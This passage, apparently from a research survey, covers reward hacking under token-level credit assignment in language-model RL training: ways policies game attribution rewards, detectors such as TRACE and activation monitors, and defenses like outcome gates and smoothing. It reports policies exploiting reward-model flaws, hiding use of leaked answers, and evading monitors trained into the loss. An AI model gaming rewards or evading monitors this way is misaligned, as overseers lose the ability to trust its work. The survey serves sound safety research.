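| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% | 7.66 |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2% | 6.93 |

P2T did very well in mathematics but only matches GRPO here. One reason may be that in mathematics it added a process reward model's score for each step to a right-or-wrong check, while here both methods used the same reward model. RED did much worse than GRPO even though it has the soundest guarantee about the best policy, possibly because poor scores for unfinished text slowed its learning. Hu and colleagues ran both rival methods in their own set-up, which may not suit those methods.

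The version that uses only gradient sizes ended well below the starting policy. It kept every response's average advantage the same as in GRPO, so the decline came entirely from how it distributed the advantage over tokens. A possible cause, based on the formula, is that DATC amplifies the gains of high-credit tokens and shrinks their losses, so training can make these tokens more likely even if they don't raise the score. With signed credit, they are the tokens that the reward model's gradient favours, but with sizes alone they tend to be unlikely tokens in places where the policy was unsure.

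Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the rule for splitting credit in this training run selected tokens regardless of their merit. The reward fell as well, so this isn't reward hacking, and any developer would notice the failure. A weaker bias of the same kind could be much harder to see.

### Does finer credit encourage hacking?

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame sequence-level rewards for several training problems, including length bias and occasional reward collapses. When every token carries the same advantage, a long sentence influences the update more than a short one because it contains more tokens. Longer answers are also a familiar way to hack a reward model, so uniform credit may contribute to hacking as well as being vulnerable to it.

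The paper doesn't conclude that finer credit is always better. People judge whole responses, usually for reasons such as a wrong claim or an unhelpful refusal, which are properties of sentences. Dividing a noisy score among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise and pass on the reward model's local quirks. The method therefore divides the score among sentences first. It replaces each sentence with several alternatives, measures how the score and the sentence's internal representation change, and summarises the changes as an influence vector. A bargaining rule then sets the shares by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the sentences' utilities. Because a logarithm falls steeply near zero, the rule avoids leaving any sentence with almost nothing.

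If two sentences have unrelated influence vectors of lengths 3 and 1, the rule gives them 75% and 25% of the score. The lengths don't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the score, so a sentence that lowered it could still receive the 75%, much as a harmful phrase can under ABC. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Chen and colleagues train that network together with the policy, so its attributions can drift. They report more stable training and describe the method's alignment with preferences as competitive.

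The evidence on length is mixed. In the last 25 rounds of training, the base Llama model's responses averaged 498 tokens with DATC and 605 with GRPO, although the DATC responses scored higher. Responses were also shorter with DATC for the base Qwen model, but longer for the instruction-tuned one.

Chan and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that ABC could make over-optimisation worse because it is designed to optimise the reward model's score more effectively. They saw no more over-optimisation than with ordinary training, but add that they had "not explored this fully". The other methods also speed up training. *Grad2Reward* matched GRPO's performance in a little over half as many steps, and P2T reached GRPO's best accuracy on one benchmark in a quarter to a third as many. If quality starts to fall after a certain amount of optimisation, a developer who keeps the old number of steps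 will pass that point sooner.

If attribution only made learning faster, stopping training earlier would be an easy fix. It would be more serious if attribution led to worse text for the same amount of optimisation. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues plot reward against the policy's distance from its starting point, and both find that policies trained with attribution get more reward at a given distance. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvement is genuine. But the reward in these plots is the reward model's score, and a policy that found a simple exploit, such as a few connectives that raise every score, would also get a lot of reward without moving far.

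### The missing experiment

Plotting quality instead of the reward model's score would settle this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's "gold" reward model already makes this possible for sequence-level training. The new experiment would train a smaller reward model on the gold model's labels, then freeze it and use it for both the scores and the attributions.

The experiment needs at least four groups of policies that differ only in how training assigns credit. One gets the whole score at the end, one gets it split evenly across the tokens, one gets the attribution's shares shuffled among the tokens, and one gets the real attribution. The even split shows the effect of giving rewards earlier. The shuffled shares show whether it matters which tokens get the credit, as they did for DATC.

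The comparison should match policies by their distance from the starting model rather than by the number of training steps. Training also has to continue until the gold score falls in at least some runs. Cheng and colleagues' policies trained for hundreds of steps before exploits appeared, and one then collapsed within five updates, so a short run or widely spaced checkpoints could miss the collapse. Because the gold model may make some of the same errors as the smaller one, people should also compare a sample of responses without knowing which method produced each one.

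Finally, researchers would need to count exploits, which they could define as passages whose removal lowers the frozen reward model's score but not the gold score. These would include padding, repeated phrases, empty closing sentences, stock connectives and any new patterns readers find. To distinguish an exploit rate of 5% from one of 8% with the usual 80% power, the researchers would need about 1,060 responses from each of two policies. They would also need several training runs per method, since the policy may learn a different exploit in each run.

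If attribution only speeds up training, the gold scores of all four groups should follow the same curve when plotted against distance. If it helps policies find flaws in the reward model, the gold score should peak at a shorter distance with the real attribution than with the shuffled shares, and exploits should be more common. If it steers policies away from filler that happens to accompany good answers, the gold score should peak at a greater distance and reach a higher value.

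## Detecting a policy that is gaming its token rewards

A developer who trains a single policy has no comparison groups and often no gold score, so they have to look for signs of gaming within that one run. Researchers don't appear to have built a detector for gaming of attribution-based rewards. The four checks below are based on the ways of gaming already described, and related studies have tested similar ideas on other kinds of reward.

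### Comparing the sum with the score

The simplest check subtracts the sequence-level score from the sum of the token rewards:

D = Σₜ rₜ − r

If D keeps rising during training while held-out quality stays flat, the policy may be exploiting an incomplete attribution. In the earlier example of three jointly necessary words, D is 2. For ABC, SCAR, and the method of Koo and colleagues, D is zero by construction, so the check can't detect credit that moves between tokens.

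Some false alarms come from the calculation. With RED and Integrated Gradients, the developer has to compare the sum of the credits with the score minus the baseline's score. Integrated Gradients also has a numerical error that shrinks with more gradient evaluations. Better writing can raise D as well. If a proof needs all five of its steps, removing one at a time gives credits that sum to 5, so a policy that learns to leave out redundant steps would look as if it were gaming the reward.

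P2T never sums its rewards, so a different comparison suits it better. A developer could compute exact influences for a small sample of tokens and compare them with the gradient estimates that Wu and colleagues use. If the estimates increasingly exceed the exact values and the overestimated tokens become more common, the policy may be exploiting the approximation.

### Removing the credited tokens

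Another check is to delete or rewrite the tokens that received the most credit, perhaps the top tenth, and score the result with both the frozen reward model and an independent judge.

| Reward model's score | Judge's score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The tokens deserved credit |
| Falls | Stays the same | The policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The attribution credited the wrong tokens |
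| Stays the same | Falls | The reward model misses something that the judge values |

Deleting words can also break the grammar, which lowers both scores and can hide gaming. Removing the same number of random tokens shows how much of the drop comes from this damage. Repetition causes false alarms because the scores may not fall if the response makes the same point elsewhere, so the developer should remove all the copies together.

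Rewriting avoids broken grammar but can change more than intended. *RATE* (2024) therefore has a language model make a second rewrite that reverses the first, and compares the two rewrites. Suppose a response scores 2.0, a rewrite without its stock phrase scores 1.4, and a second rewrite that restores the phrase scores 1.6. The phrase seems to be worth 0.6 if the first rewrite is compared with the original response. Comparing the two rewrites shows that the phrase is worth 0.2, and the other 0.4 comes from the rewriting.

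*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) separates changes in format from changes in content. A score that rises with format alone suggests gaming. Akter and colleagues also audit the altered texts for validity, because a format change that alters the meaning would cause a false alarm.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, removed information from the prompt instead of the response. They gave Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems and a "math book" containing the answer, and told it not to use the book's solutions. A reward model scores only the text, so it can give a high score to a copied answer with plausible working. When a reward model chose the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share of responses that disclosed using the solutions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%.

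To catch this, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the solution with one from an unrelated problem and asked the model again. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response stating that the model had used the book, then scored the longer text with the reward model. In a stricter version, they added the sentence only if the original answer was right and the new one was wrong. They did the same for a task called BiasQA, in which the model chooses a pronoun and the cue is a stereotyped profession.

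They then trained the model on preferences taken from these scores. For the larger of their two reward models, the table gives the share of unfaithful explanations, meaning responses that reached the expected answer only with the cue and didn't admit using it.

| Training | Math book: one answer | Math book: majority of 16 | BiasQA: one answer | BiasQA: majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 27.6% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
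| Ordinary reward model | 24.8% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| Sentence added if the answer changed | 29.1% | 34.6% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| Stricter version | 25.6% | 34.3% | 12.1% | 15.2% |

Across both reward models, the added sentence reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons. The two exceptions are in the table's first column of results. The gains are clearer on BiasQA than on the math book, where the majority figures stay well above the untrained model's. The test that triggers the sentence is also part of the measure of success, which may make the method look better than it is. The method works only when the developer already knows which cue to remove.

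### Comparing two attribution methods

The agreement check computes credit in two unlike ways, such as attention and Shapley values. If aₜ and bₜ are the two methods' shares for token t, based on the size of the credit where it has a sign, then

½ Σₜ |aₜ − bₜ|

is the fraction of credit that would have to move to turn one split into the other. Unlike a rank correlation, it ignores reshuffling among tokens with almost no credit. Gaming would appear as a growing distance on the policy's new responses, concentrated on tokens that the training method credits and the other method doesn't.

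A large distance alone is weak evidence of gaming, because attribution methods often disagree on ordinary text. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) found such disagreement in two widely available reward models. One method calculated how much each of a model's 64 components contributed directly to the score. The other swapped a component's activity between a good and a bad response and measured the change in the score. The average rank correlation between the two methods was −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for the other. On one pair of responses, the direct method ranked the last layers highest, while swapping had its largest effects in the first layers. The study used only three pairs per model and examined components rather than tokens, but the methods disagreed even though no policy had been trained to make them do so.

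The baseline therefore has to come from the starting policy's responses. Even then, a policy that writes longer or more complex text may increase the distance without gaming anything, and small changes of wording can shift attributions. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that the credit is good either, because two accurate methods will both credit stock connectives if the reward model really does give points for them.

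### Following trends during training

The trend check plots the concentration of credit, response length and repetition against a held-out measure of quality. One measure of concentration is 1/Σₜαₜ², the effective number of tokens that share the credit. It is 200 when 200 tokens have equal shares, and about 4 when one of them has half the credit and the rest is divided equally among the others. A sharp change in concentration, length or repetition while quality stalls or falls is a reason to read the responses.

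In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a reward for longer reasoning led models to fill space with line breaks and repeated text, and training sometimes collapsed permanently. But length and repetition can also rise in a successful run. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one in which an agent received a reward of 0.02 per message and began sending duplicates. It also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward, so a search limited to highly credited text could miss such side effects. The concentration of credit can also change harmlessly, as in *Grad2Reward*, where the shares flatten as the judge becomes more confident.

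In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector could find when hacking began. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a 0.5 bonus for responses with a certain feature, such as self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings. They dated its onset to the step when two smoothed measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature.

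They then gave a language model agent the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the scores without the bonus. The agent could compare early and late responses and run its own analyses. A simpler monitor judged the reasoning at each step separately.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Tone (blessings) | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |
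| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad responses. Such features generally took longer to exploit, so a developer should first watch for phrases that are already more common in good responses.

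The agent found all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. The onset was easier to define than in ordinary training because the two scores differ only by the bonus, which makes their gap exactly 0.5 times the share of responses with the feature. A developer without a clean score needs an independent judge, which may disagree with the reward model for reasons unrelated to gaming. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a measure that uses the policy's own log-probabilities instead of a judge. This measure detected when a policy trained with a weak verifier had stopped improving.

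### How early a response earns its reward

A policy that exploits a loophole may have its answer before it writes out its reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called TRACE to detect this. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the policy to answer at each, and plots the average reward against the fraction of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.

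Suppose forced answers after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning earn rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The area under this reward curve is about 0.33. A response that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8 at the start and 1 from then on, for an area of about 0.98. TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the average for the policy before training.

In one test, Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised the correct answer to each mathematics problem as its ID number. They measured detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks found). TRACE scored close to the maximum of 1, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, TRACE reached 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1.

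Overthinking can cause false alarms, because a policy that keeps writing after it has found the answer also has a high area. That sensitivity could be useful for token rewards, since doubling the length of the honest response above with filler at the end raises the area from 0.33 to 0.66. TRACE doesn't show whether the filler is there because it draws credit, but the curve could supply the second attribution for an agreement check, because its rise over each stretch of text shows how much that stretch added to the expected reward. This works only for tasks where the policy needs its reasoning to reach the answer.

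### Signs in hidden states

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, label individual tokens from a policy's internal activations. Their policy, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote programs for a test system with three known flaws. The prompt described the flaws and included an instruction not to exploit them. Before training, the policy almost never exploited them. Another language model wrote examples of exploiting the flaws, considering and rejecting an exploit, and solving the problem honestly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran these examples through the policy as it was before training and fitted a monitor to its activations. They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the policy that had learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

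The monitor gave a random hacking token a higher score than a random honest one 99.5% of the time. This figure leaves out passages that only considered an exploit, which are harder to classify. The monitor flagged a whole response if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. It flagged all 278 hacked responses and wrongly flagged 14 of 275 honest ones (100% recall, 95% precision). Ten of those 14 contained exploit-related reasoning, including one that chose an exploit but ended before writing any code. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the response threshold after looking at the trained policy's outputs, so these results may be somewhat optimistic.

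Half of the test responses were hacks, and precision would be much lower if hacking were rare. If only 1% of responses were hacks, the same error rates would give about five false alarms for every hack caught.

Such a monitor may also miss gaming of token rewards. Policies in this experiment often reasoned openly about the exploit before using it. A habit of adding an empty closing sentence may have no comparable internal sign, because training can reinforce it even if the policy does not represent the reward. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also found token-level signals, often before the hack appeared in the output, but tested only one reward-hacking benchmark. Text-based detectors also have trouble with new settings. In *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines eleven datasets, training a detector on one type of task brought uneven gains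 that did not carry over to other types.

### When the detector becomes part of the reward

If a developer penalizes whatever a detector flags, the policy can learn to evade the detector instead of stopping the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried two ways of using their monitor in training, with three runs of 720 steps for each. One subtracted 4 points from the reward of every flagged token and withheld the bonus for passing the tests from heavily flagged responses. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, and the policies solved more held-out problems honestly than those trained without the monitor. A simpler linear monitor worked about as well.

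The other method added the monitor's score to the training loss and let gradients flow through the monitor into the policy. Training could then lower the score for the same text by changing the policy's activations. With the original monitor, hacking eventually returned in all three runs. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran the known hacked responses through the final policies, the monitor flagged none of them. It still scored hacking tokens higher than honest ones more than 99% of the time, so a new threshold might have restored detection, but they didn't test this.

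Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores would teach a policy to hack only after its full reasoning, though they haven't tested this. A policy can also pass a detector by writing useless text. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) therefore counts a run as hacked if its accuracy falls below half of the untrained model's.

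Keeping one detector out of the reward helps, but may not be enough. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training against a language model monitor can weaken a separate deception probe, and vice versa. A developer can test for this by replaying known exploits during training and checking whether the detector still recognises them, although a detector that passes may still miss new exploits.

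## Properties that make an attribution-based reward harder to game

A detector can find gaming only after training has started to reinforce it. A developer can also remove some opportunities for gaming beforehand by choosing a token reward with the seven properties in this table. None of the six methods compared earlier has all seven.

| Property | Test | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | The token rewards of every response add up to its score, or the token weights average 1 | Raising the total reward without raising the score |
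| Outcome comes first | A wrong answer never earns more than a right answer to the same question | Collecting token or step rewards instead of solving the problem |
| Stability | Paraphrasing a response moves only a small fraction of its credit | Choosing words for the credit they draw |
| Natural reference texts | A classifier can't easily tell the altered texts from real responses | Credit that reflects the reward model's reaction to blanks |
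| No gain from copying or splitting | If the score stays the same, so does the combined credit of a repeated phrase or divided sentence | Repetition, padding and strategic punctuation |
| Frozen, separate network | Saved responses get the same credit at every checkpoint | Drift in the attributions |
| Bounded shares | No token carries more than a set share of the update | One wrongly credited token dominating the update |

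### Fixed totals and outcome gates

A developer can easily make the token credits add up to the score by adding any difference to the last token's reward. Complete responses then keep the order that the score gives them, which GRM and ADOPS achieve for step rewards. The policy can still gain in the middle of a response by writing text that takes credit from earlier tokens.

Many tasks combine a reliable check with a learned score for the reasoning, and the policy may chase the learned score. In a survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that rewarding only outcomes can beat process reward models in reinforcement learning, partly because noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. An *outcome gate* keeps the learned score but counts it only when the outcome is right. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*,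 use one to train a policy to write programs. The reward is

R = F + C + C × Q

where F is 1 if the response has the right format, C is 1 if the program passes every test, and Q is a reward model's score for the reasoning, between 0 and 1. A well-formatted response earns 1 if its program fails and between 2 and 3 if it passes, however good the reasoning looks.

The trained policy averaged 57.4% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for one trained without Q and 50.4% before training. In a later version of the paper, renamed *ReCode*, Fan and colleagues tested looser rules over 500 training steps. When every response received Q, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. Multiplying Q by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict gate. In mathematics, the gated reward raised the average on three benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%,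 but about 60% of that gain came from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME24.

The gate doesn't prevent gaming among correct answers. If every program in a group passes, GRPO magnifies even tiny differences in Q, as it does with GAR's similarities. Fan and colleagues see this as a benefit, because ordinary GRPO provides no training signal for such a group. But on problems the policy always solves, the reasoning score alone determines what training reinforces.

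P2T could use a similar gate by dropping its token rewards when a solution fails, so that high step scores could no longer make up for a wrong final answer. Sound steps in failed solutions would then get no credit, though crediting them is one of the main reasons to use step scores. A gate also only works for tasks with a reliable way to check answers.

### Stability and smoothing

Smoothing makes attributions less sensitive to wording. SmoothGrad, a common smoothing method, averages gradients over many copies of an input with random noise added. For text, the copies could have some words swapped for synonyms. If a word would get a credit of 0.6 and its synonym 0.2 in the same place, and each copy swaps the two with a probability of ½, the smoothed credit is 0.4 whichever word the policy wrote, so the policy gains nothing by preferring one of them.

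*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces MeTFA, which estimates each feature's median credit instead of its average, so that a few extreme copies can't distort the result. It finds a confidence interval for the median and averages the values inside it. On images, ten copies cut the variation in gradient attributions by more than half. Most of this benefit comes from smoothing in general, since MeTFA's attributions varied only 5% to 11% less than SmoothGrad's on noisy images. MeTFA also stabilised a text classifier's attributions when Gan and colleagues swapped half of the words, on average, for synonyms. With ten copies, P2T would need ten forward and ten backward passes per response instead of one of each.

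A policy trained on smoothed credit can adapt to the smoothing, so the most relevant test is an attack designed with the defence in mind. Gan and colleagues edited 100 images to push the images' attributions towards a chosen target. The table gives the average distance from that target for three attribution methods, and higher numbers mean better protection.

| Attribution method | No defence | MeTFA, ordinary attack | MeTFA, adaptive attack | Protection lost to adaptation |
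|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 | 58% |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 7% |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 9% |

MeTFA still gave some protection against the adaptive attack in every case, but the attack removed more than half of the protection where MeTFA had worked best. The attack had to move both the smoothed and the unsmoothed attributions towards the target. A policy needs to move only the smoothed credit, so these results may overstate how well MeTFA would protect against one.

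Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, change the network itself. Their method, ATEX, moves an input a short way in the direction of its attribution, to xⁱ, and then sideways, at right angles to the attribution, to xᵖ. It fine-tunes a new network g to match the original network f:

g(xᵖ) ≈ f(xⁱ)

If changing the input perpendicular to the gradient doesn't change the output, the gradient has to keep pointing in the same direction. On small pictures of clothing, the rank correlation between the old and new attributions after the largest untargeted edits was 0.69 with the defence, compared with 0.54 for a network with smoothed ReLU units alone. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.0% as the defence covered larger edits. Tang and colleagues tested only small greyscale images. A developer who fine-tuned a reward model this way would also have to check that its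 scores hadn't become worse.

Stability can conflict with *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an attribution reflects the network. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that taking stability to the extreme produces a constant attribution, which would split the reward evenly across tokens. Moderate smoothing may avoid the conflict, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) found that it usually improved both properties. On a combined measure of faithfulness, MeTFA lowered the scores of two image methods (from 0.47 to 0.43 and from 0.40 to 0.37) but raised a third's (from 0.24 to 0.28). *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that the right balance depends on the task.

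Smoothing can also break the fixed total. Suppose three copies of a three-token text each score 1, and a different token gets all the credit in each copy. Every token's median credit is 0, so the smoothed credits add up to 0 instead of 1. Adding the missing point to the last token restores the total, but that token then gets the whole reward, as in sequence-level training.

### Natural reference texts

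Removal methods score texts with gaps in them, and the reward model may react to the gaps themselves. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Painting over the sky should make no difference, but the picture may then look so unlike the training data that the prediction changes. A generative model can fill the gap with something plausible, but it may have biases of its own. Bhalla and colleagues instead train the classifier to ignore the removal of unimportant parts, an approach they tested on images. Doing the same with a reward model would change the network that supplies the score.

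For text, a language model could write the replacements. Scoring five replacements for each gap takes five times as many reward model runs as scoring one blank, and generating them takes additional time. Using generated replacements can also change what the credit measures. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between filling gaps without regard to the surrounding features and filling them with values that fit those features. The two approaches give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent.

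Suppose a reward model gives one point for a worked example and none for the phrase "for instance". In natural text, half of all responses contain both and the other half contain neither. If removed text is replaced with blanks, the worked example gets all the credit. If it is replaced with natural text, either one implies the other, so whichever comes first raises the expected score from ½ to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each gets ¼ on average, so the phrase gets as much credit as the example, although a developer would want a stock phrase like this to get none.

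Nor is a familiar reference always a neutral one, as Wu and colleagues found with the end-of-turn token.

### Copies, splits and prefix scores

Burnat and Davidson proved that exact Shapley values can't rule out gains from splitting. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit, that no ranking of strongly correlated features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Completeness here is a property of a ranking, not of a sum. The proof uses the fact that equally good models can rank correlated features differently. Two copies of a phrase are an extreme case, since one reward model might rely on the first copy and another on the second.

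Grouping related features is a partial solution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions can fail on simple functions with only one group of correlated features, while attributions to whole groups can succeed. A developer could therefore treat all copies of a phrase as one unit and remove them together. The copies can be hard to find because a policy can paraphrase. A program that matches too loosely will also merge separate points.

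Prefix scores, which RED uses, avoid the problem without any grouping. Dividing a passage differently can't change its total credit, and a second copy that leaves the score unchanged earns no credit. But prefix scores require the reward model to score unfinished text. This conflicts with the need for natural reference texts and may explain RED's poor results in the comparison by Hu and colleagues.

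### Frozen networks and bounded shares

A frozen, separate attributing network takes extra memory and can't learn about exploits that appear during training. One compromise is to retrain it only between rounds and check how much the credit for a saved set of responses has changed. DATC only partly keeps attribution frozen and separate, because its credit also depends on the policy's current probabilities.

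Bounds on each token's share of the update are easy to add, and both P2T and DATC have them. DATC caps each token's weight at 4, so a single token in a 200-token response can carry at most 2% of the update. A stock phrase of 20 tokens could still carry 40%. Limiting phrases instead would require phrase boundaries, which the policy can influence. The cap also limits deserved credit, so if one wrong word ruins an answer, that word still carries at most 2% of the update.

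Even several of these properties together are not enough. The version of DATC that used only gradient sizes had a fixed mean advantage, a frozen reward model and apparently the same limit on weights, yet it ended well below the starting policy.

### What a complete attribution can't reveal

Suppose a response uses emphatic language with strength x. One reward model scores it as x and another as 3x − 2x². Both models give 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the baseline of x = 0, so a complete attribution assigns the language a credit of 1 in both cases. But reducing x to 0.9 lowers the first score to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.08, so the credit doesn't show whether stronger or weaker language would increase the reward.

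Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. *Linear* means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function. The proof makes two assumptions:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and the features can vary within that neighbourhood.
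- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

For any two behaviours near the input, there are then two models, one with each behaviour, in which the feature gets the same attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell the models apart. In the worst case, any test based on it has a true-positive rate no higher than its false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

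The problem extends beyond contrived models. For curves axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, the credit and the slope at x = 1 have different signs 25% to 50% of the time for a range of baselines. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

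This matters for token rewards because training similarly depends on whether another token would have been better in that position. A positive Shapley value means only that a token helped on average compared with a blank, not that it was better than the alternatives the policy might have written.

The theorem is less damaging to rewards than to explanations. It covers every model in a large class, whereas a developer has one reward model and can query it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove it for continuous features and say that it extends to discrete features with enough values, but tokens have no natural order, so they can't be increased or decreased. A policy also samples many responses, and their scores provide evidence about other tokens that a single attribution doesn't. The theorem doesn't cover P2T, *Grad2Reward* and DATC because they use plain gradients. Gradients are reliable for small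 enough changes, but replacing a token is a large change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly on many altered inputs. In one of their examples, a test of whether a model is sensitive to ten features needs about 20,000 evaluations to reach a detection rate above 90%. For a 200-token response, scoring five likely alternatives at each position would take 1,000 reward model runs. That is too slow to do for every response, but a developer could do it for a small sample and check whether highly credited tokens score higher than their alternatives.

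### When the score is wrong

All seven properties concern how a score becomes token credit, and none of them corrects the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art, and found biases in all of them. They then tried to remove some of the biases without retraining. For hedging, they averaged a reward model's internal activations over answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but" and over direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The correction removes that direction from the activations h just before the model computes its score:

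h′ = h − α(p · h)p

At α = 1, nothing remains in that direction.

| Bias | Before correction | Result of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favours long answers, and several newer ones penalise them | Average correlation between length and reward falls from 0.10 to 0.04 on general instructions |
| Hedging | Accuracy falls by an average of 22.6% when the right answer sounds unsure | All five models penalise hedging less |
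| Position of the answer | Preferences vary by 2% to 28% between positions | Significantly less variation in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models back the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they can otherwise judge correctly | Harmful agreement falls only with trade-offs, such as less helpful agreement |
| Style of particular language models | Average correlation with reward of about 0.1, and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models | Hard to separate from content |

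The corrections did little harm to the reward models. Applying the length, hedging and position corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. But the correction strength α has to be chosen carefully, because in a test of stated confidence, α = 1 raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Fein and colleagues didn't train policies on the corrected scores.

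Accurate token credit can help a policy learn such a bias faster, as with the stock connectives discussed earlier. If a reward model penalises hedging, accurate credit puts the whole penalty on the hedging words. Correcting the reward model would also correct credit from Shapley values or gradients, provided the developer recomputes them. It wouldn't change the share of the reward that ABC gives each token, because the correction comes after the last attention layer.

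Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with n unbiased reward models, the true reward of the trained policy approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the gap takes about four times as many models. If the models share a bias, adding more of them brings the policy closer to the one that is best under the biased average. Shapley values suit this approach because averaging the credits from several models gives exactly the credits for their average score.

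An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for scoring. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, because they share most of one network or average the parameters of several, but the more the models share, the more mistakes they may have in common. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined several real reward hacks and found that ensembles didn't prevent them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgements of several language models. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, apparently because the policy had found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.
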